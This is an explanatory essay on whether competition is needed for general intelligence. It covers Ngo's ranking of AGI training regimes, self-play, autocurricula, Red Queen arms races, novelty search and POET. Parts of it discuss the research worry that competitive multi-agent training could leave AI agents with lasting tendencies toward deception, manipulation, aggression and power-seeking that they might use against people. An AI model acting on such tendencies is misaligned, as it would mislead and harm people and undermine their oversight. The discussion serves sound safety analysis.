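# Competition as a source of general intelligence, and of deception, aggression and power-seeking

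## What the question means: selection, scarcity and rivalry

Whether a mind needs competition in order to become intelligent is an old question in evolutionary biology and a newer one in artificial intelligence (AI). In AI it comes with a worry, that the same competition would leave the mind deceptive, aggressive or hungry for power. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, joined the two in 2020 in a short piece on how engineers might train artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of ability that people have. Ngo ranked four ways of doing the bulk of the training:

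1. training a language model, a program that produces text, to answer questions correctly;
2. training an agent, a program that takes actions, on a range of limited tasks such as games;
3. training an agent on general tasks in a large simulated world, over long periods;
4. training many agents together in a world where they compete.

Ngo claimed that the order runs from the safest and hardest to the most dangerous and easiest. A question-answerer has no experience of acting and may have no goals, but many researchers at the time expected that a system would need experience of a real or simulated world before it could answer hard questions. An agent trained on games gets that experience and its goals stay small, but it may be useless at everything else. Long training in a rich simulation should produce broader skills, but it would also reward the agent for pursuing large goals. Competition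 adds a steady supply of new problems, because each agent that improves makes the others' tasks harder. Ngo thought this could speed up the growth of general intelligence, as it had in human evolution. Competition could also teach agents deception, manipulation and aggression, which they might later use against people.

Ngo labelled the ranking speculative and did not defend it fully, but he did base a proposal on it, which was to start training in the dangerous regimes and finish in the safe ones. In January 2021, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* used milder wording, describing training many agents together as "one of the most likely ways we might build AGI" and one of the most dangerous. Ngo added that he did not believe all eight claims as stated.

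### Reward, self-play and curriculum

In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a rule or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely next time. Nobody has to show the agent the right move. The score can come from the result of a chess game, which persuasion can't change, or from the approval of a human judge, who can be fooled. For most of the method's history, researchers thought of it as a tool for strategy games and robots, but as *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) recounts, they now use it on language models too. This makes the categories in Ngo's list less distinct, since a model that answers questions may have had a lot of training by reward.

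In self-play, an agent trains by interacting with copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). OpenAI used self-play to train a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, with 80% of games against the newest version of the system and 20% against older ones (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). OpenAI included the older versions to prevent what it called strategy collapse, in which an agent learns the few tricks that beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against other opponents.

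How much an agent learns from competition depends heavily on its opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if past versions are chosen as opponents in proportion to how often they have appeared, the agent wastes time on some that are too weak or too strong to teach it anything. The paper instead samples from the whole pool of old opponents and favours the more challenging ones.

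A curriculum is the sequence of tasks or environments on which an agent trains. Designing one by hand is laborious. Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) presents self-play as a way to automate the design, because an agent playing against a copy of itself always faces an opponent at about its own level. When many agents keep setting each other new problems, the resulting sequence is an autocurriculum, a term Ngo takes from Joel Leibo and colleagues.

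Language models now have their own version. In the scheme that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) lays out, a model in the role of challenger writes problems and a model in the role of solver tries to answer them. One system of this kind, R-Zero, pays the challenger

1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

less a penalty for repeating itself, where p is the solver's estimated rate of success. The pay is highest, at 1, when the solver succeeds half the time, and it falls to zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails. So the challenger gains nothing by crushing the solver. It behaves more like a teacher with a good sense of difficulty than like an opponent, although the literature files both under self-play.

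### Three things called competition

Part of the difficulty with Ngo's ranking is that "competition" covers at least three things. Selection means keeping some variants and discarding others according to how well they perform. Scarcity means there is less of something (food, mates, places in the next generation) than the agents could use. Rivalry means another agent acts against you, so its skill makes your task harder.

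Scarcity, selection and rivalry don't always occur together. Suppose a gardener sows a hundred plants in poor soil, too far apart for their roots to meet. There is scarcity, because every plant is short of nitrogen. If the gardener saves seed only from plants that grow past knee height, there is also selection, but there is no rivalry, because no plant makes things worse for another. A lone animal looking for food in a lean winter faces only scarcity. It may learn a lot, but it has no rival and, within one lifetime, there is no set of variants to select among. Two friends who play chess all afternoon have rivalry without scarcity or selection. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is an equal loss for the other, but nothing runs short and the loser can still play next week.

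Biologists have had trouble with the same ideas since Charles Darwin, who warned in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he meant "struggle for existence" in a "large and metaphorical sense". In his examples, two dogs in a famine literally struggle with each other over food, while a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, though he conceded that it would be more proper to call the plant dependent on moisture. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, notes that Darwin's phrase covered both natural selection and ecological competition. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Natural Selection* also lists a mix of checks on population growth: shortages of food and nesting sites, but also predators, disease and harsh climate.

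*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' success correlates with that of their offspring. Competition for a scarce resource, he wrote, is "not integral to the argument". Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also cites test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers and the raw materials lasted, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary strand by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes, without either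 needing to act on the other.

Not everyone accepts the broth as a case of selection, since one strain becomes a larger share without anything dying or running short of resources. James Lennox and Bradley Wilson objected in 1994 that a theory of selection should distinguish growth under some environmental check from growth under none. Glymour replied in *Is Pure R-Selection Really Selection?* (1999) that their own example does contain checks, but conceded that related cases support the complaint. Nanay argues in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005) that limited resources matter to whether selection can explain why organisms have the adaptations they do. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Matthewson argues in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2015) that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the populations in which natural selection works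 in its fullest form.

This dispute matters less for artificial systems than it may seem, because an engineer can decide which programs to discard. An engineer who keeps every program that scores above a fixed threshold, however many there are, selects without scarcity.

Selection does not even require a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) works through a thought experiment that the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous, in which a combination lock has 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase appears would take an expected 26²³ seconds, or about 10²⁵ years. Holding each wheel in place once it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to come right one at a time. There is only one lock, so it has no competitors. Adding more searchers helps little if they cannot keep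 partial successes. With a billion tries, one guesser can expect to find a phrase of about six letters, while a billion guessers with a billion tries each can expect to find one of only about twelve.

Arthur counts the usual method of training a neural network as the same kind of process, since it changes the network's settings in many small steps that each tend to reduce the error. This stretches the definition somewhat, because each training step follows a calculated slope while the wheels of the lock turn blindly, and Arthur grants that the definition may cover too many processes. The arithmetic still holds, but it doesn't explain where the target comes from, since the lock's phrase is chosen in advance. Someone who believes that intelligence needs rivals can accept all of this and still ask what, other than a rival, would keep setting harder phrases.

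Rivalry is also easy to confuse with relative scoring. Ecologists distinguish hard selection, in which an individual's fitness does not depend on what the rest of the population is like, from soft selection, in which it depends on how the individual compares with the others it interacts with (Bell, Kovach and colleagues, 2021, *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*). A relative score can exist without an opponent. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of planning programs descended from the Go program AlphaGo, found the term "self-play" used for single-player tasks in which a system earns its reward by beating its own earlier version's score. A route-planning program trained this way has to meet a changing standard, but its earlier version does not obstruct its routes.

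Real and simulated worlds usually mix selection, scarcity and rivalry. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo describes a group of agents rewarded for gathering virtual food. If they share one food supply, an agent that eats first leaves less for the others, which is scarcity starting to become rivalry. An agent that learns to watch where another digs and get there first is fully a rival. The same agents may also form coalitions and invent ways to communicate, and Ngo credits cooperation as well as competition for human language and culture. If agents in such a world turn out clever or nasty, researchers can tell which factor was responsible only by running the world again with one factor removed.

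### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that competition is necessary for general intelligence can be read in three ways. The strong reading is that no other route exists, and one clear counterexample would refute it. The weaker reading is that other routes exist but need far more computing, data or human effort. A single success without rivals would not refute this reading, and testing it requires comparing the two routes when they get similar resources. The historical reading is only that intelligence on Earth arose through competition. This can be true even if the strong reading is false, as the example of rubber shows. For centuries rubber came only from plants, but chemists then learned to make it without them, at first at a much higher price.

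Ngo ranks regimes by how easy or hard they are, and the 2021 phrase "most likely" also makes the ranking a forecast of what engineers will end up doing. Ngo's main evidence is that human intelligence evolved among other humans. That is some reason to take the competitive route seriously, but it is poor evidence about relative difficulty, because human ancestors had rivals, partners, shortages, predators and changing climates all at once, and there was no second run of human evolution without rivals to compare with the first.

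### Skill and motive that carry over

General intelligence here means skill that carries over to tasks the learner did not train on. It comes in degrees, and one rough measure is how much further training a new task requires. Evolution did not select people for accountancy or flying aircraft, yet they can learn such work in a few years. By contrast, Ngo noted in 2020 that agents that did very well at Go and the strategy game StarCraft, both hard tasks, did not seem to have very general cognitive skills. Mastery of a difficult game is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence unless the player is also tested on different tasks.

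The same caution applies to deception and aggression. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that carries over to situations unlike those of training, and it differs from a move that is merely right within one game. Poker has the standard example. A bluff is a large bet on a weak hand, made so that the other player will give up a better one. It causes a false belief and players keep doing it because it pays, so it is deception in the plain sense of the word. It is also arithmetic. Take a single round of betting in which the bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, with P in the pot and a bet of B. If a fraction q of such bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins P + B with probability q and loses B otherwise. The opponent does equally well by calling or folding when

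q = B / (P + 2B),

which is one third for a bet the size of the pot. A player who never bluffs is easy to beat, since opponents can fold to every large bet, so any program that plays poker well will bluff at something like the right rate.

The poker program's play, over any number of hands, can't show whether it would mislead its owner about a bank balance. To find out, an observer would have to put it in a situation where misleading someone gains nothing or breaks the rules, and see whether it still misleads them. The same test applies to hoarding. Collecting minerals is part of playing StarCraft, whereas power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, options or influence beyond what the task needs. It becomes a disposition when the agent keeps doing it in other settings. Ngo's fear that competitive training would leave an agent with lasting motives is about dispositions in this sense.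 Both that fear and the hope for general intelligence depend on transfer from the training world to the real one, but skills and motives may not transfer equally well.

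## The view that intelligence needs rivals

The best-known argument that a mind needs others to learn against comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). It starts with a game in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to place 72 stones along the edge, enclosing the other 289 points. A learner who finds this by trial and error has nothing left to learn. But if a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block the ring and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

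Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By this definition, an agent that trains alone can become only as clever as its environments demand. They called the bottleneck of building more and more environments by hand the "problem problem". They proposed that life on Earth avoided this bottleneck because every species that changes also changes the environment of the others.

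The Go comparison is a little unfair because it sets a trivial solo game against one of the deepest games for two. Someone placing stones alone runs out of things to learn because the task is small. Most children also run out of things to learn in noughts and crosses, even though they play against a rival, while a mathematician can work alone on prime numbers for a lifetime. The argument is stronger on a practical point, that a rival can supply the next problem once the learner has solved the current one.

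### Arms races and the Red Queen

The idea comes from evolutionary biology. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), describe how an adaptation in predators can change what natural selection favours in their prey, and how the prey's counter-adaptation can then do the same to the predators. They argue that if organisms adapted only to lifeless surroundings, evolution would just track the weather. A cold spell might favour thick fur for a while, but the next change would be as likely to undo the trend as to continue it. Other evolving lineages can keep selection going in the same direction for much longer.

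Leigh Van Valen, an American biologist, had come to a similar idea from fossils. Within many groups, a lineage's chance of dying out seemed to be about the same however long it had already lasted, which is odd if adaptation makes lineages steadily better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation was that their enemies improve too. *A New Evolutionary Law* (Van Valen, 1973) treats each species as playing, to a good approximation, a zero-sum game against other species. The explanation became known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises it, species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness does not change. For example, a fox may be a much better hunter than its ancestors and still catch the same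 share of rabbits.

Neither idea implies endless improvement. Dawkins and Krebs did not claim that most evolutionary change comes from arms races, and they listed several ways in which a race can end. One side may die out, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees have, or the race may be cyclical. Competing species also tend to diverge instead of escalating, for instance by eating different food. Palaeontologists still argue about how much living enemies matter over long periods compared with climate and the movement of continents.

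Arms races also don't necessarily produce intelligence. Water fleas have coevolved with a bacterium that infects them, and neither has become intelligent. A rival creates pressure to adapt, but that pressure favors intelligence only if no other change, such as a thicker shell or a faster life cycle, would do the job with fewer resources.

### How an autocurriculum runs

To turn the arms race into an account of learning, Leibo and colleagues separate learning which strategy to choose from learning how to carry it out as a sequence of small actions, which they call an implementation policy.

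Suppose two tennis players meet every week. The server discovers that wide serves win points and practises until they are reliable. The receiver starts losing points from the usual position and learns to stand wider. Now the best serve is down the middle, which the server has never had to hit well and must learn. Once the server has learned it, standing wide stops working and the receiver has to adjust again. Each adjustment presents the other player with what the paper calls a challenge, a change in how good one policy is relative to the alternatives, and the whole series of challenges is the autocurriculum.

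Neither player has to experiment for the sake of it. An agent that learns by reward ordinarily faces a trade-off between doing what has worked and trying something that might work better. If it never experiments, it can get stuck in a local optimum, a habit that works better than any small variation on it but worse than something quite different. When a rival learns to exploit the habit, it no longer earns as much reward, and the agent switches to something else just by doing what now seems best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

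They distinguish two kinds of autocurriculum by where the challenge comes from. The tennis players face exogenous challenges, which come from a competitor at the same level. Endogenous challenges arise inside a group when its members' interests conflict. Suppose a village shares a fishing ground. Each boat gains by taking more fish, so the stock collapses unless the village agrees to punish overfishing. But punishing people is a burden that everyone would rather leave to a neighbour. If the village hires a guard, somebody has to check on the guard. Each solution creates another problem of cooperation, often on a larger scale. The "rivals" in this theory therefore include partners who cheat a little. Competition between groups can also help to settle conflicts within them.

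An autocurriculum may also fail to keep producing new challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, players who favour rock teach their opponents to play paper, which leads to scissors and then back to rock. In a game with few strategies, learners should approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own play, and new challenges stop appearing. For complexity to keep growing, the game has to be large. The opponent should be neither too strong nor too weak, and learners must remember how to beat old strategies, or those strategies will return. Leibo and colleagues thought that self-play in chess and Go, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero program, seemed able to keep producing new ideas.

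They were less sure about the general case. Asked whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, their own answer is "Perhaps not." Other animals have rivals too, and nothing in the mechanism explains why only humans accumulated so many inventions. They suggest that the difference was a long cultural memory, which worked as a ratchet in two loops:

- **Cumulative culture.** A growing population competes harder for resources, somebody finds a better method, and others copy it. The population then grows further, and a large population is less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies.
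- **Self-domestication.** Larger groups offer more openings to free riders and violent individuals. People punish aggression together, sometimes by execution, and over generations hot-tempered aggression becomes rarer. Greater tolerance helps communication, which makes joint punishment easier to organise.

So even in the theory's own account of human evolution, rivals alone are not enough to produce general intelligence, and one of the theory's two loops selects against a form of aggression.

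### The arithmetic of an even match

Part of the case for rivals needs no biology. Suppose an agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins with probability p. Its average reward is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This equals 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when the agent wins or loses 99% of its games.

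Low variance slows learning because a typical algorithm compares each result with the average. If it compares games in batches of eight, all eight end the same way less than 1% of the time in even matches, but about 92% of the time for an agent that wins 99% of its games. The algorithm learns nothing from such a batch because no result differs from the average. The square root of the variance also limits the average update that training can make, and it falls from 0.5 in even matches to about 0.1 for this agent.

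In the extreme case the agent never wins. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, call it "a lost cause" to train a beginner directly against a grandmaster, because the beginner would never receive a reward to learn from. Self-play avoids this by matching the agent with an exact copy of itself. If there are no draws and each takes both sides equally often, the agent wins half its games, whether the two are novices or masters. The copy improves as the agent does, so p stays near one half.

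An even match does not guarantee that there is anything to learn. When two people bet on coin flips, the outcome always has a variance of 0.25, but they never get better. The formula also applies without an opponent. If p is the chance of solving a puzzle, anyone who can sort puzzles by difficulty can keep p near one half, which is roughly what R-Zero rewards its challenger for doing. The advantage of self-play is that it doesn't require anyone to sort the puzzles.

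### Scarcity as a separate driver

Crowding can partly replace a skilled rival as a pressure to learn. In "Malthusian Reinforcement Learning" (2018), Leibo and colleagues proposed a scheme in which agents live on simulated islands, and a type of agent that does well on one island becomes more numerous there in later rounds. The newcomers share the same resources, so each agent gets less, and the agents have to find something new just to get as much as before. This pressure comes from the number of agents and would exist even if none of them were skilled. The scheme is named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes led to larger populations.

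A game about clams shows the logic. A young clam can swim around until it chooses to settle, after which it stays put and feeds at a steady rate until the game ends at step 250. Richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away, out of sight. A lone clam gets no food while it swims, so every small improvement means settling sooner. It ends up settling at once and never finds the richer spots. But if many clams start together, those whose shells touch get no food. Each clam then does better by swimming a little further than its neighbours, and a large enough crowd will spread until some clams reach the richer spots.

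Leibo and colleagues see the same process in human history. By about 14,500 years ago, people were living in nearly every kind of habitat on land. The researchers find no evidence that curiosity drove this spread and point instead to population growth and changes in climate. Population growth fits their argument well, but a changing climate can force people to adapt even without competitors.

Agents can also benefit from each other's presence. In a second game, agents graze on two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more by sticking to one kind. Eating one kind makes room for the other to grow, so agents with different specialties help feed each other. Because "life is not a zero-sum game", Leibo and colleagues wanted a method that would find such partnerships as well as contests.

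### Skills that nobody knew how to reward

Engineers can easily reward an agent for winning a game or collecting virtual food, but it is much harder to reward theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* predicts that if general intelligence comes from agents training together, their most interesting behaviour will not be directly rewarded. Researchers would choose rewards that matter little in themselves but lead agents to compete and cooperate. Agents competing for virtual food might then form theories of their world's physics, which would interest researchers far more than how much food they collected.

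Theory of mind could develop through this kind of competition. Once one forager has learned to watch another and get to the food first, the second benefits from setting off in the wrong direction when it is being watched. The first can see through this only by tracking what the second believes about being watched. Each new skill becomes useful because of the one before it. Leibo and colleagues mention a theory that human intelligence grew out of a similar contest for social rank.

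The skills that agents learn by competing depend on the game. A coalition requires at least three agents whose interests partly overlap. Two players in a zero-sum game such as chess or Go have no reason to seek an ally, so they cannot learn to build coalitions from it, however long they play.

### The only route, or the cheapest

None of these authors quite claims that a mind can become generally intelligent only by facing rivals. Leibo and colleagues (2019) come closest, saying that research on agents in single-player worlds has fallen into a "solipsistic trap". But they accept that more varied environments would raise the limit on what agents can learn, and they mainly object to the labour of building them. They conclude that a research programme that copies only individual abilities, such as memory and planning, is "likely incomplete". Ngo makes a weaker claim in *Multi-agent safety*,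 treating competition among agents as a possible route to AGI and allowing that challenges from a complex environment could play a similar role.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who developed AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton start from the same premise as the Go argument. They argue that an agent needs data that keeps improving as the agent does, and that any fixed method of generating data will soon fall behind. But they do not defend the strong claim, since they expect the new data to come from the agent's interaction with its environment, which need not contain an opponent. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human-made proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. Silver and Sutton place self-play in board games in an earlier "era of simulation", whose agents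 did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he compares human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one, and predicts that attempts to reach superintelligence through language models will fail. He imagines releasing a language model in a society that believes the Earth is flat. He argues that the model would retain that belief however much it improved its own code, because it couldn't interact with the world. The model in this story lacks a way to make observations, and a rival with the same beliefs would not supply one.

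Competing agents may still have a place in the company's plans. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked at DeepMind on agents that learn to compete and cooperate, will oversee the company's science team. But one appointment is weak evidence of how the company will train its systems.

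## The view that hard and varied tasks are enough

Rivals help a learner by keeping its tasks near the right difficulty and by giving it new ones. Researchers who doubt that intelligence depends on competition accept this, but they argue that such tasks can also come from other sources. An animal living alone in a forest has to cope with changing seasons and hidden food. A computer program can generate puzzles and sort them by difficulty. Two people carrying a piano downstairs must each predict what the other will do, much as chess players must, though they want the same outcome. A reader can work through the millions of problems recorded in a library without competing with anyone.

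The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley go further and argue that competition can hinder discovery by discarding ideas that would have been useful later.

### How a contest can narrow the search

Lehman and Stanley work with evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection by repeatedly scoring a population of candidate solutions and copying the best with small random changes. The score normally measures how close each candidate comes to a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out that the way to a goal may first lead away from it. For example, pulling on a Chinese finger trap tightens it, so to get free you must first push your fingers together. If candidates were scored on how far apart they got their fingers, the algorithm would discard any that pushed inward before they could get free.

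The same thing could happen in biology. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) imagines an animal that needs three parts for a working eye. Each part raises its food needs by 1%, and one or two parts are useless. If the least fit always die, the first animal with one part dies and eyes never evolve. Under weaker competition, its descendants may last long enough to acquire the other two. If 1% more food means 1% fewer offspring, animals with one part would take about 69 generations to halve in number relative to animals with none. Real eyes probably didn't evolve this way, since even a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful, but other traits may have needed steps that gave no advantage at the time.

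Lehman and Stanley also draw on the controversial view in biology that selection is not the main reason some lineages became complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the first cells were about as simple as a cell can be, so lineages that changed at random had more room to become complex than to become simpler. On this view, much of nature's variety comes from organisms that found a new way of living that had few competitors and plenty of unused resources.

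A defender of competition can answer that crowding pushes organisms into empty habitats, as it did the simulated clams. Competition would then still drive the variety, even though the most successful organisms are those that escape it.

### Searching for novelty

To test the claim about narrow searches, Lehman and Stanley took the goal out of the score altogether. In their algorithm, novelty search, a candidate scores well by behaving differently from those before it:

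1. Run each candidate and record what it did, for instance where a robot ended up.
2. Find the k most similar cases in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those cases.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Copy the highest scorers with random changes and start again.

The score of a behaviour x is therefore

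ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for ending near the goal, another, called novelty search, rewarded them for ending where no robot had ended before, and a third gave out scores at random. In the easier maze, the goal-based version and novelty search each succeeded in all 40 runs, but the goal-based version needed 56,334 trials on average and novelty search only 18,274. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, random scoring in four and the goal-based version in three. Under the goal-based version, robots that drove into a dead end next to the goal scored well, so their descendants filled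 the population and kept ending in the same dead end. Novelty search stopped rewarding the dead end once several robots had been in it.

Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then keep earning novelty by wandering off in new directions. Novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, and the goal-based version succeeded in two. Novelty search also succeeds less often in harder mazes. In tests for *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24.

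Novelty search also involves competition, since only the highest scorers reproduce and a robot's score falls when others end up near it. The experiment removed a single fixed standard of success. A rival can also get a learner out of a dead end, by exploiting the habit that keeps it there. The maze results show that a learner can get out without a rival, but not that this works better. Lehman and Stanley warned readers against concluding that novelty search is better in general, although they later extended their criticism of objectives to science funding and education in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

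### A threshold instead of a contest

Natural selection only requires an organism to live long enough to reproduce, and doesn't measure novelty. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) built an algorithm on this idea, with one population of mazes and another of neural networks that try to get through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Neither gets anything extra for doing better than that.

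Suppose a random change gives a maze one more turn. If some network can still solve it, the maze has offspring, some with even more turns, and networks that can solve those mazes have offspring too. In a single run, Brant and Stanley got a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and networks that could solve them, without a novelty score or an archive. The two populations coevolve, as foxes and rabbits do, but a maze and a network both succeed when the network solves the maze, so neither gains from the other's failure.

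Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, found two weaknesses in this scheme. Once a network can solve a maze, the algorithm doesn't favor solving it better. The algorithm also throws out any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn it with a little practice, so difficulty rises only by chance.

The height of the threshold matters a great deal. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, studied a simulated world called Chromaria, where creatures must settle on ground with colours similar to those of their bodies. Every creature that settles reproduces, and its body becomes part of the ground, which gives later creatures new colours to match. Places are scarce because the world keeps at most 100 parents and drops the oldest to make room, but no creature can keep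 its place by outperforming another.

Soros and colleagues ran Chromaria 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each, and varied how closely the colours had to match. They sorted the creatures' colours into 216 types. With a strict threshold of 95%, a run produced about 51 of these types, with 87.5% about 178, and with 75% all 216. With no threshold, the creatures also covered every type, but they gradually lost the ability to settle and every run stagnated. Variety therefore needed some selection, but not a contest. The experiment doesn't show whether intelligence would grow under the same conditions, because the creatures never had to do anything harder than find a place to settle.

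### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Evolution also depends on a supply of new variants. Biologists call the capacity to produce them evolvability. They often attribute it to selection, arguing for instance that a changing environment favours lineages that can change with it. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) proposed an explanation that needs no pressure to adapt.

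Suppose some families in a country move house often and others rarely, and children move about as often as their parents did. After a few centuries, the frequent movers will have reached remote villages, while the others will mostly live near where they started. A visitor who interviews one person per village will think that people in the country have started moving more often, even if the average person moves no more often than before.

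Lehman and Stanley got this result with simulated organisms on a grid, where each square stood for a way of life. Each organism had a heritable chance, initially 5% per generation, of shifting to a neighbouring square. In a population of 40,000 without selection, the average chance across all organisms stayed the same, but the average across occupied squares rose. They then started again with a single organism, gave every organism two offspring, and allowed only five organisms per square. This time the average across all organisms rose too, because lineages that reached empty squares had room to multiply. Chance alone decided which organisms survived within a square, so none could outcompete another. Simulated maze robots gave similar results.

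This partly answers the objection about crowding, because the overall rise in evolvability depended on limited space but not on skilful rivals.

Later work narrowed the claim. Wilder and Stanley (2015), in *Reconciling Explanations for the Evolution of Evolvability*, distinguished evolvable individuals, whose offspring vary a lot, from evolvable populations, whose members together can produce many different forms. They simulated networks of ten genes under several kinds of selection. When the target kept changing, individuals became more evolvable than under random drift, but populations did not. Selection that penalised organisms for having the same form as others produced the most evolvable individuals and populations. Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016), in *On The Critical Role Of Divergent Selection In Evolvability*, concluded that selection pressure is critical after all, and that pressure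 to be different works better than pressure towards a goal.

Pressure to adapt can also increase evolvability. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that self-copying computer programs evolved higher mutation rates, which helped them in entirely new environments. Separately, the programs evolved ways to adapt quickly to environments their ancestors had met. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates very easily and works like a switch. But simulations in *The variability of evolvability* showed that the type of selection alone does not predict whether evolvability will increase. The word "inevitable" in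 the 2013 title now looks too strong. Still, a changing environment need not contain a rival, so these results don't show that rivals are necessary.

### Who invents the tasks

To train a capable agent, an engineer needs tasks that are both varied and suited to the learner. Like R-Zero's challenger, a task-setter can aim for problems that the learner solves about half the time, so that successes and failures are as mixed as wins and losses between evenly matched opponents.

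Matching puzzles to a learner's ability does not take much skill. Psychologists can measure hearing by playing a slightly quieter tone after each one a person hears and a slightly louder one after each miss. The volume settles where the person hears about half the tones. The same rule would keep a learner solving about half its puzzles as it improved, without any competition.

Wang and colleagues list several ways to automate the choice of tasks. One starts a robot close to its goal and moves the starting point further back over time. In another, a teacher program picks whichever task the student is improving at fastest. This avoids tasks such as guessing coin flips, where the student has even odds of success but nothing to learn.

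However, adjusting the difficulty only produces more of the same kind of task. Making a tone quieter makes it harder to hear, but somebody still has to think of using music instead. Supporters of competition can reply that rivals create new problems for each other just by getting better, without anyone having to design them.

In practice, rivals often stop doing so. Lehman and Stanley's review of earlier experiments found arms races that went in cycles, settled into mediocre play or left one side too far behind to learn. *Caring versus Sharing* reports that researchers can help keep both sides learning by moderating the "virulence" of the stronger one. They no longer reward it most for winning every time, so it behaves more like a teacher.

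Competition also leaves much of the task unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that in most, if not all, coevolution experiments, the opponents change but the rest of the environment stays fixed. They argue that no amount of practice at Go will produce an intelligence that can write poetry or invent mathematics. People invented the rules of Go, so self-play also relies on someone to supply the task. Wang and colleagues would rather have an algorithm invent the environments too, as the POET algorithm does for simulated obstacle courses.

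But someone has to design that algorithm, and one that generates obstacle courses will never generate a law exam. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says that endless innovation requires, among other things, a domain that always has something new to learn, and notes that researchers still have no satisfactory way to measure such innovation. Simulated worlds full of rivals, such as Tierra, have also struggled to keep producing anything new. In Tierra, self-copying programs compete for a computer's resources, and this competition produced parasites and then resistance to them, but not a lasting supply of new developments.

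A large body of human writing supplies hard and varied tasks for a while, because people have already invented the tasks in it. The people who wrote it had ancestors who competed, and many of the writers were trying to win an argument. This supports the historical claim that competition helped produce human intelligence, but a learner can use the writing without going through the same competition.

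A task-setter can therefore match difficulty to the learner without a rival, which is a strong point in favor of tasks. The case for tasks is weaker on invention, because someone has to define the range of tasks a generator can produce, but rivals in a fixed game have the same limitation. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking that competition is the only route to general intelligence, though it doesn't show that the other routes take less work. Where people already have a game as deep as Go, self-play saves them from writing a task generator, and they would need a good reason to write one anyway.

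## The view that competition breeds hostile motives

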